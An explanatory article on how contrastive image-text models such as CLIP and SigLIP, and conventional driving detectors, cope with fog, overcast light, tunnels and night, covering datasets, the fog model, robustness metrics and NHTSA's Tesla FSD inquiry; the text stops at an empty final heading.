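# How well image-text models such as CLIP cope with fog, overcast skies, tunnels and other weather and lighting shifts

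## How do image-text models recognise things, and what is a weather or lighting shift?

CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP are computer-vision models that learned to recognise things from pictures on the web and their captions. Older image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed list of categories, and they could answer only from that list. With CLIP, the user types a description of any category and the model scores a photograph against it. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, and ALIGN and SigLIP come from Google. The technical name for the family is contrastively pretrained vision-language models, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) describes this kind of training as the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual representations. Many chatbots that accept pictures contain an image encoder of this type, and the encoder determines what visual information reaches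 the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

A camera on a car may film the same street in sunshine, fog, rain and darkness. The buses and traffic signs don't change, so a recognition model should give the same answers in all four conditions. Driving researchers have tested whether models do this mostly in fog, in rain and at night, and far less under overcast skies and in tunnels.

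### Two encoders and one matching task

An image-text model such as CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder turns a photograph into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same with a caption. The image encoder is now usually a Vision Transformer, a neural network that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The model rescales every arrow to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The cosine of the angle between two arrows, called their cosine similarity, then measures how well an image and a text match. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

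Training consists of matching captions to pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and fed them to CLIP in batches of 32,768. Within a batch, the model compares every image with every caption, which makes about a billion comparisons, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that training minimises, the contrastive loss, as follows for a batch of $N$ pairs:

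$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, the dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity, and $t$ is a scale that the model learns. The fraction on the left is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The fraction on the right is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. When both approach 1 for every pair, the loss approaches zero. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of the batch size, 32,768. Training lowers the loss by turning the embeddings of true pairs towards each other and those of false pairs apart.

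SigLIP replaces this choice among thousands of captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-caption pair. The probability of a match is $\sigma(t\,x\cdot y+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $b$ is a learned offset. Zhai and colleagues found that this method works clearly better than the CLIP loss in batches smaller than about 16,000, works about equally well in large ones, and needs less memory.

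Neither loss compares one photograph with another. A picture of a bus in fog ends up near a picture of a bus in sunshine only to the extent that such pictures have similar captions, and a caption that mentions the fog pushes the two apart. Radford and colleagues altered the original CLIP's training images only by cropping them at random, so the model never trained on artificially darkened or faded copies. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison between images. In the last fifth of training, the model also learns to match the embedding of a fragment of a picture to the embedding of the whole, but this addresses missing parts of the picture rather than a loss of light.

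The captions are mostly alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a public collection whose builders searched a web archive for images with alt-text, downloaded them, and used a CLIP model to discard the pairs that matched badly. OpenAI gathered CLIP's data by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, to cover many subjects. SigLIP 2 uses a Google collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Nobody selected these pictures for their weather, and outsiders mostly cannot inspect them. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that many such models come with little information about their training data, which makes their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions hard to predict.

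### Zero-shot classification, with numbers

To sort photographs with such a model, a user writes one description for each category, such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a truck". The text encoder embeds the descriptions, and the image encoder embeds the photograph. The photograph is given the category whose description has the highest cosine similarity to it. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on the task. To produce probabilities, the model multiplies each similarity by the scale $t$ and applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each result and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all descriptions.

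Suppose that a photograph of a bus has a similarity of 0.27 to the bus description and 0.25 to the truck description. With a scale of 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP, the scores are 27 and 25, and the probability of "bus" is

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88.$$

The model reports 88% for the bus and 12% for the truck, on the strength of a difference of 0.02.

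Similarities of this size are normal. *LAION-5B* removed English pairs only when the similarity fell below 0.28, so a picture and a caption that belong together need not score much higher. The level also depends on the model, so a raw similarity means little by itself. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the cut-off for the best-matching 30% of DataComp, another web collection, is 0.281 under one version of CLIP and 0.243 under a larger one.

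The label depends on the margin, which is the difference between the picture's similarity to the best-matching description on one side of the decision and its similarity to the best-matching one on the other. Suppose fog lowers the bus similarity by 0.015 and raises the truck similarity by 0.01. The scores become 25.5 and 26, and the model now gives "truck" a probability of 62%. If the fog instead lowers both similarities by 0.05, the picture's embedding has arguably changed more, but the answer is still "bus" at 88%. In general, according to Koddenbrock and colleagues, a corruption (an artificial degradation such as simulated fog) flips the label when the degraded image is more similar to some other description than to the one that won on the clean image. With a thousand descriptions instead of two, more of them score close enough to the winner to overtake it.

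The percentages are somewhat suspect because they depend on the scale. CLIP's training began with a scale of about 14, at which the same two similarities would give the bus 57%, though the order of the answers would not change. Users of SigLIP usually compute class probabilities with a softmax too, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, and SigLIP's offset $b$ has no effect on them because it adds the same amount to every score.

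The wording of the descriptions also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was long the standard test, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before the bare category name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded descriptions. Their best model reached 76.2%, and the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. However, the model can pick only from the descriptions it receives, so if it is shown a tram and given only "bus" and "truck" to choose from, it will return one of the two.

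### Three ways of using the model

Zero-shot use leaves the model unchanged. A second option is to keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier scores each category with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and it learns the weights from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues observe that the zero-shot method is itself a linear classifier, with weights that come from the text encoder. In their tests, zero-shot classification did about as well, on average, as a classifier trained on four labelled examples per category. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder itself on data for the task.

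A foggy photograph has the same embedding whether the model is used zero-shot or with a linear classifier, and only the decision boundary differs. Fine-tuning also changes the embedding, which can improve or worsen recognition. Radford and colleagues preferred linear classifiers for their own evaluation because fine-tuning can hide weaknesses in what a model learned in pre-training by compensating for them.

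In *ClearVision*, Sivaraman, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on 11,178 images from roadside cameras in Ames, Iowa, to tell rain, snow and dry weather apart. The model was right on 97.2% of daytime images and 63.4% of night-time ones. Here the weather is what the model has to identify, and the lighting shift is the change from day to night.

### What counts as a weather or lighting shift

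A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a change in the mix of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or kinds of weather. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ of images and labels. The training data combine the domains in proportions $q_d^{\text{train}}$ and the test data in proportions $q_d^{\text{test}}$, and a shift means that these proportions differ. Fog, for example, may be absent from the training data, or it may be so rare that the model learned it badly. It is absent for a detector trained only on clear-day driving footage. For CLIP it is probably just rare, since 400 million web pictures can hardly have contained no fog, but how much they contained is unknown.

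A shift can change how a scene looks, what it contains, or both. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues, 2023) defines both kinds of change precisely for simulated and real driving images, and the definitions also apply to weather. Let $x$ be the image, $C$ the classes of the objects in it and $B$ the boxes that mark their size and position. An appearance gap is a difference in $P(x\mid B,C)$, which means that the same objects in the same places produce different pixels. A content gap is a difference in $P(C)$ or $P(B\mid C)$, which means that some objects become rarer or more common, or appear elsewhere in the frame.

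A weather or lighting shift, in the strict sense, is purely an appearance gap, in which the air, sky or illumination changes but the objects and labels stay the same. Fog over an unchanged street is one example, and an overcast sky comes close. Rain can also create a content gap by keeping pedestrians indoors, which can change a model's score even if the model handles wet images perfectly. In a tunnel, lamps replace daylight, but the sky, pavements, side streets and most of the pedestrians also disappear, so lighting is only one possible cause when a model does worse there.

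Real recordings come close to the strict case but don't fully meet it. For the *ACDC* dataset, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove the same Swiss routes in fog, at night, in rain, in snow and in normal conditions, and used satellite positioning to match each of 4,006 bad-condition images to a normal one from nearly the same spot. Each pair shows the same buildings but different traffic. Fog and darkness also destroy information. Some regions were unreadable even to people, so the annotators checked the matching clear image and the surrounding video before settling the label. A bus hidden by fog therefore keeps its label, even though a model that sees only the foggy image cannot be expected to supply it. ACDC also shows how overcast weather can go unnoticed, because a grey, dry day meets its definition of "normal": daytime, good visibility and no rain or snow.

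A simulator can change one thing at a time, though its images are not real. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) varied cloudiness, rain, fog and time of day in simulated driving scenes, along with the density of vehicles and pedestrians.

Accuracy can also drop simply because the images are harder. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a conventional object detector, not an image-text model, on 30,000 daytime driving images. Its mAP, the standard detection score (higher is better), was 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on the rest. A second detector, trained on 30,000 non-daytime images, scored only 25.3 on the images where the first scored 23.6. Training on darker images therefore recovered less than two of the seven points. Most of the loss seems to occur because images taken in poor light are harder, or show harder scenes, whatever the detector was trained on.

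The effect of a shift also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues used images from the same collection but asked their model only to list which of nine kinds of object were present. The model, trained on a roughly even mix of day and non-day images, scored 87.1% on a similar mix and 89.7% on non-day images alone. They suggest that noticing tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car. Emptier streets may also have helped, because "no cyclist" is then more often the right answer.

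### Why CLIP looked robust in 2021

CLIP's reputation for robustness goes back to its first publication. One standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on seven other collections of images of the same categories, which included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%. They reasoned that a model which never trained on ImageNet cannot use patterns peculiar to it. Consistent with this, training a linear classifier on ImageNet with CLIP's embeddings raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the seven collections fell slightly. They did not claim to have found the cause, since the size and variety of the web data, or the use of captions, could also explain the result.

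None of the seven collections isolates weather or light, so the result gave reason to hope that CLIP can cope with fog but did not test it. Radford and colleagues also found that zero-shot CLIP reached only 88% on handwritten digits, which hardly occur in its training data. A very simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. They called it a "naive assumption" that a large and varied enough training set would make all data familiar. Zero-shot CLIP was also weak on tasks close to driving, even without bad weather. It did poorly at recognising German traffic signs, and its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random.

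## Why are fog, overcast skies and tunnels used to test driving perception?

In a car camera's images, fog obscures distant objects with a pale haze, overcast skies remove shadows, and a tunnel replaces daylight with artificial light within a second or two. Researchers have a simple mathematical model of fog and have tested recognition in fog for years, but they have no comparable model in common use for overcast skies or tunnels.

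### What fog does to an image

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Between a parked car and a camera, the droplets deflect some of the car's light away from the lens, and they also deflect daylight from elsewhere into it. The car gets fainter while the fog in front of it gets brighter. The standard model adds up the two effects at each pixel:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

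Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records, $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that gets through. It depends on the distance $d$ in metres and the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which is larger in thicker fog.

If $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, the transmission $t$ is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, at 50 metres and $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, at 100 metres. Suppose a dark car with brightness 0.1 stands in front of a wall with brightness 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the fog has brightness 0.8. In clear air the car and the wall differ by 0.4. At 50 metres the camera records 0.54 and 0.69, a difference of 0.15. At 100 metres it records 0.71 and 0.76, a difference of 0.05. The fog's own brightness cancels out in the subtraction, so the contrast between two things at the same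 distance is multiplied by exactly $t$.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, visibility equals $2.996/\beta$, or about 150 metres in this example. Weather services use the term fog only when visibility is below one kilometre, so $\beta$ is at least 0.003 in any fog.

Fog doesn't fade a picture evenly, because the loss of contrast depends on distance. With $\beta = 0.02$, a pedestrian 10 metres ahead keeps 82% of the contrast, while a truck at 150 metres has almost vanished. A filter that greys out the whole image by the same amount therefore tests something different. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) acknowledge in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* that the fog model assumes equally thick fog everywhere, and that its single value for the fog's brightness generally holds only by day. At night,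 headlamps and street lights illuminate the fog unevenly.

### What overcast skies and tunnels do

Under a clear sky, most of the light on a road comes directly from the sun. It casts hard-edged shadows, reflects brightly off car bodies, and makes the sunny side of an object much brighter than the shaded side. Clouds scatter the sunlight, so it arrives from the whole sky. Shadows weaken to a soft dark patch under each vehicle, colours look duller, and the sky becomes a flat white or grey. The scene is also dimmer, often by a factor of about ten, but the picture need not look dark because the camera compensates with a longer exposure or more amplification.

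Overcast light could make recognition harder or easier. A model that relies on sharp shadows to find cars loses that clue, and a white van may blend into a white sky. But cloud also removes hard shadows that can hide a pedestrian and glare from a low sun. People can read an overcast photograph about as easily as a sunny one, so cloud destroys very little information, unlike fog. If a model did much worse under cloud, the cause would probably be the model rather than missing information in the image, which makes overcast light a cleaner test of robustness than dense fog.

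Few datasets make this test easy, partly because overcast describes both weather and light. *IUPUI Driving Videos and Images in All Weather and Illumination Conditions* (2021) treats it as light. The dataset's file names record weather and illumination separately, and illumination can be direct light, overcast or dark, so "foggy and overcast" and "foggy and dark" are different categories. BDD100K gives each image a single weather value, so a rainy street under heavy cloud is labelled only "rainy".

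Tunnels are lit by rows of lamps, often with a colour cast, which leave darker stretches between bright patches. The entrance and exit are probably the hardest places. Daylight outside can be hundreds of times brighter than the lamps inside, and a camera can capture only a limited range of brightness in one exposure. If the exposure puts a grey car in daylight at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an identical car just inside the tunnel, in light 200 times weaker, comes out at 0.0025, which is almost black and hard to tell from sensor noise. On the way out, the camera's exposure is set for the lamps, so everything beyond the exit turns white. Automatic exposure corrects this after a delay. If the delay is half a second, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres before the correction. Many car cameras reduce the problem by combining several exposures into one picture.

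Tunnels also lack much of the usual surroundings. *ContextVLM*, a study by Sural, Naren and Rajkumar of whether AI models can recognise driving conditions, describes tunnels as often visually uniform, with few distinct features. Satellite positioning fails completely inside them. The study lists 24 driving conditions, which don't include overcast skies, and the parts of a self-driving system that each one affects most. It lists perception for fog, but for tunnels it lists working out where the car is and deciding how to behave.

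### Why these conditions make useful tests

Labeling images is expensive, and simulating a change of weather lets researchers reuse existing labels. To make *Foggy Cityscapes*, Sakaridis and colleagues added simulated fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which people had already outlined the cars, pedestrians and other objects. The outlines still fit the foggy versions because adding fog did not move anything. Testing in real fog requires new photographs and usually new labels.

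Researchers can also grade severity, at least for fog. The three standard versions of *Foggy Cityscapes* use $\beta$ values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. Researchers can therefore find roughly how thick the fog must be before a model starts to miss things. Real images seldom come with severity levels. BDD100K, for example, gives thin haze and dense fog the same tag.

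Drivers meet all three conditions on ordinary trips, so failures in them matter more than failures on, say, sketches of buses. But fog and tunnels are rare in the data researchers collect. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found only 13 foggy images among the 10,000 in BDD100K's validation set, the part reserved for checking models during development. They used the dataset to test detectors in rain, in snow and at night instead. Sural and colleagues note that nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset, has no tunnels. Of the 1,467 images they labelled by hand, they took 346 from the web because the driving datasets lacked some of the conditions they wanted.

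Rare conditions make useful tests because a model that has seen hardly any fog in its driving footage, for example, must rely on what it learned elsewhere. But their rarity also leaves few real images to test on. Overcast skies are common in driving footage, and researchers have neglected them for other reasons, perhaps because nobody expected large drops in performance.

### The main test sets

Most of the evidence on weather and light comes from a handful of collections.

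| Test set | Contents | Overcast or tunnel labels |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Real driving images, 69,863 for training and 10,000 for validation, with tags for weather, scene and time of day | "Overcast" is a weather tag and "tunnel" is a scene tag |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Real street photographs with simulated fog, 550 of them with carefully refined fog and detailed labels | None |
| ACDC | 4,006 real images from Switzerland, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow | None; a dry overcast day counts as normal |
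| DAWN | About 1,000 real road photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms | None |
| Five-condition detection set | Driving images sorted into clear day, clear night, rainy dusk, rainy night and foggy day | None |

BDD100K is the only one of the five with labels for both overcast skies and tunnels. Each image has one label for weather, one for scene and one for time of day. The scene labels include "tunnel", "city street", "highway", "residential", "parking lot" and "gas stations", so a motorway tunnel is labelled "tunnel", not "highway". *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), which compares how detectors behave in different parts of BDD100K, leaves out tunnels, parking lots and gas stations.

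In BDD100K, the labelled frame is normally at the tenth second of each video. An exposure change at a tunnel entrance lasts only a few frames, so the labelled frame will rarely show it. A good score on the dataset's tunnel images would therefore be little evidence that a model copes with entrances and exits.

The training set has 8,770 overcast images and the validation set has 1,239, about one in eight. Comparing them with "clear" images is risky because, according to the counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, 86% of the overcast training images were taken in daytime, against only a third of the clear ones. Only 72 overcast images were taken at night, presumably because clouds are hard to see in the dark. Comparing the two tags directly would therefore mostly compare day with night, and a detector could easily look better under cloud. A fair comparison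 would use the 7,551 overcast daytime images and the 12,454 clear daytime ones.

The tags may be somewhat fuzzy. Yu and colleagues trained a network to predict them, and it was right about 50 to 60% of the time on average across the weather and scene categories. Some of the errors must come from the network, but choosing between "clear", "partly cloudy" and "overcast" is also a matter of judgement.

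The realism of *Foggy Cityscapes* depends on how accurately Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the distance to every pixel. They used pairs of photographs that two cameras took side by side, but the raw estimates had large holes and errors. To repair them, they divided each photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface. Where a patch had too few reliable measurements, they gave it the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. They then applied the fog formula with the repaired distances. Any remaining error would put the wrong amount of fog on an object, for example by leaving a distant wall clearer than the car in front of it. They also published *Foggy Driving*, a set of 101 real foggy images, as a check on real weather.

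ACDC and DAWN contain images of real bad weather, but both datasets are small. The ACDC figures in the table come from *SUSTechGAN* (2024), which reports 1,006 night images and 1,000 for each of the other conditions. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that accept text descriptions, used 926 images from DAWN. A rare class such as "bus" may therefore appear only a few dozen times in one kind of weather.

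In the five-condition set, researchers usually train detectors only on the clear-day images, then test them on the other four conditions. Clear night differs from clear day mainly in lighting, and foggy day differs mainly in weather. Rainy dusk and rainy night differ in both, so a low score there doesn't show whether lighting or weather caused it.

Simulated data offer the cleanest comparison for overcast skies because the scene can stay the same while the weather changes. Virtual KITTI 2 contains computer-generated drives with versions for fog, rain, morning, sunset and overcast skies. *Robust Onion* used 16,740 of its images.

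### How much conventional detectors lose

These tests usually evaluate object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. Conventional detectors learn a fixed list of classes from labelled boxes and have no text encoder, so their results provide a baseline for image-text models but don't show how those models perform.

Michaelis and colleagues published an early large benchmark in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including weather effects, noise, blur and digital artefacts, to three standard image collections at five levels of severity. Their summary score is a detector's average accuracy over all 75 combinations, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, kept 60% of its accuracy on one collection of everyday photographs, about 50% on another, and only 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. These figures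 average over all the corruptions, so they don't measure the loss in fog or snow alone.

Michaelis and colleagues' more lasting result was that larger image encoders made Faster R-CNN more robust, raising the share of accuracy it kept on everyday photographs from 50% to 57%. Keeping the encoder the same and using more elaborate methods for drawing boxes mostly left the share at about 50%. They concluded that the later stages of a detector cannot recover information the encoder has lost. One detector kept 65%, but it combined a stronger encoder with more training data and other improvements, so the cause of its gain is unclear. These results are a reason to care about encoders such as CLIP's, although the experiment tested none of them.

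Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a fast design popular in practice, and the others were Faster R-CNN and DETR, which uses a transformer. The score was mAP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the two boxes' combined area. The table shows how much of their clear-weather score the detectors lost, from the least affected to the most affected.

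| Condition | All four classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

Night is clearly the worst condition here, and fog looks almost harmless. Both results need some caution because the clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so the camera, roads and traffic changed along with the weather. One YOLO model scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), and the loss formula counts any such gain as zero. The fog is unlikely to have helped. The foggy Swiss roads were probably easier in other ways, and clear images of the same roads would have been a better baseline. The fog may also have been thin, or most of the cars may have been close to the camera, where fog reduces contrast only slightly. The losses for people suggest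 that the fog made detection somewhat harder.

Another reason the night losses are uncertain is that half of the overall score depends on only 79 vehicles. The score is the average of four equally weighted classes (cars, buses, trucks and people), but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, against 2,000 cars and 829 people. The strongest detector, YOLO11m, lost 54% overall at night and 91% on trucks. Its overall loss would have been 27% if the average had included only cars and people. There is a smaller discrepancy in the rain result, as Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images from ACDC, while *SUSTechGAN* counts only 1,000 in the whole dataset.

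Still, there are enough cars and people to show a real drop at night, and the older BDD100K comparison between daytime and other images also found a drop outside daytime. As in that comparison, part of the drop is probably because the images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar, although Mahin and colleagues attribute all of it to the change of environment.

They also measured how closely the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. Detections made with 80% confidence, for example, should be correct about 80% of the time. For the YOLO models, the average mismatch stayed below 3 percentage points in every condition. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain, and for DETR, from 44 in clear weather to 58 at night. DETR was a weak detector even in clear weather, scoring 0.28 against 0.68 for the best YOLO model, so its results are little evidence about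 transformers in general. But the differences between detectors matter for safety, because a driver can take over in time only if the system detects that its perception has degraded.

### The inquiry into Tesla's cameras

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

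NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it closed that stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and, in a second document with the same title, opened an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar surroundings when it reviewed Tesla's responses, and reports that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

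Tesla began work on an update to the warning system in June 2024. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. AP (2026) reported that the three would not have occurred, which is a stronger claim than NHTSA's wording supports. There may have been more than nine crashes, because Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting. The documents include no crash rate per mile in fog or glare, so they can't be used to compare FSD with human drivers in those conditions.

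The inquiry overlaps only partly with the research test sets. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA lists glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of interest. It notes that wipers and headlamps may deal with ordinary rain and darkness, the two conditions researchers test most often besides fog. None of the five collections above has a category for glare, and NHTSA does not list overcast skies or tunnels. The sudden brightness at a tunnel exit is physically similar to glare, but none of the documents describes a crash at one.

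Some of the regulator's questions resemble those researchers ask. NHTSA wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust were in the warning software's training and test data, and how often that software was right or wrong. If the answers were made public, researchers could learn much more from them about a system in use than from any academic benchmark.

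Tesla's answers to most of NHTSA's 24 questions were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for the other eight, including questions about individual crashes and software changes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the inquiry as still under way in October, and by early December there was no public sign of a recall or a decision to close the inquiry. NHTSA's documents don't indicate that FSD uses CLIP or any similar image-text model.

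## How is robustness to weather measured, and what can mislead the measurement?

Researchers measure robustness to weather in five main ways, four of which need labelled images. All five can mislead, and so can the test images, especially for rare conditions such as fog and tunnels.

### Accuracy drop and corruption error

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy in the source condition, such as a clear day, minus its accuracy in the target condition, such as fog. A model with a smaller drop can still be less accurate in fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses almost three times as much but is still slightly more accurate after the shift.

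Corruption error compares a model's mistakes with those of a baseline model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 simulated corruptions, including fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption $c$, they add up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five levels $s$ and divide by the same sum for the baseline:

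$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\,\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all corruptions of the model's error divided by a baseline model's error on the same corruption. A value below 1 means fewer mistakes than the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's error accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does.

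Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early neural network, as their baseline. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 0.77 and a corruption error of 0.66 in fog. But it also made far fewer mistakes on clean images (24% against 44%), so a low mCE may only mean that a model is better in general. The relative corruption error, or rCE, therefore subtracts the clean error from every term:

$$\mathrm{rCE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\,\text{base}}_{s,c}-E^{\,\text{base}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

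Relative corruption error (rCE) is the model's accuracy drop divided by the baseline's, averaged over the corruptions. By this measure, robustness seems to have declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNets.

rCE can mislead when the baseline's drop is close to zero. Koddenbrock and colleagues encountered this problem with DeepBench, their framework for testing image-text models. They cut cars, people, trams and trucks out of driving photographs and degraded the pictures with corruptions that a language model had picked from a fixed list. The list includes rain, shadow, brightness and general defects such as noise, but not fog. CLIP was the baseline.

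| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE | rCE | Mean flip rate (CLIP = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ALIGN | 0.86 | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP | 0.80 | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |

ALIGN looks ten times as fragile as CLIP by one measure and about equal by another. A rough calculation, which treats all the corruptions as one, explains why. CLIP's clean error is 0.26 and ALIGN's is 0.14. If corruption raises CLIP's error by $d$, an mCE of 1.05 puts ALIGN's corrupted error at $1.05(0.26+d)$, and an rCE of 10.39 requires

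$$1.05(0.26+d)-0.14=10.39\,d,$$

which gives $d\approx0.014$. CLIP therefore lost about 1.4 percentage points and ALIGN about 15. SigLIP's figures imply a similar drop for CLIP, about 1.7 points.

ALIGN lost much more accuracy than CLIP, but it started 12 points ahead. On the corrupted images the two models end up at roughly 73% and 71%, a difference a user would hardly notice. The ratio of 10.39 is also unstable. If CLIP had lost 0.7 points instead of 1.4, and ALIGN's results had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 21. Among the versions of CLIP that Koddenbrock and colleagues compared on driving images, the one with the best mCE also had the worst rCE. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the clean and corrupted accuracies.

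### Label flips

The label flip probability, or flip rate, is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the condition changes:

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{\text{target}})\neq f(x_i^{\text{source}})\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's label for image $x$, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. This is the only one of the five measures that doesn't require correct labels. Dividing it by the baseline's flip rate gives the mean flip rate in the table.

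A paired comparison requires two pictures of the same scene that differ only in weather or lighting. Such pairs are easy to make by simulating fog but rare in real recordings, because the traffic has also changed by the time the weather changes.

The flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the weather does, can overstate the loss of accuracy. Suppose fog changes 10% of a model's labels from right to wrong, 6% from wrong to right, and 4% from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate is 20%, but accuracy falls by only 4 points. The accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate, but a low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a useless model that always answers "car" has a flip rate of zero.

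This probably partly explains the oddest result in the table, where ALIGN changed its answers less often than CLIP but lost more accuracy. Many of the answers CLIP changed must already have been wrong. The averaging method may also matter. DeepBench's accuracy gives equal weight to each of the four classes, which range from 156 to 4,660 images, whereas its flip rate averages over all images and so depends mostly on the common classes. Across the driving corruptions, the correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.99 for ALIGN and −0.79 for CLIP. Flip rate can stand in for accuracy fairly well when accuracy changes substantially, but less well when it barely changes.

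### Effective robustness

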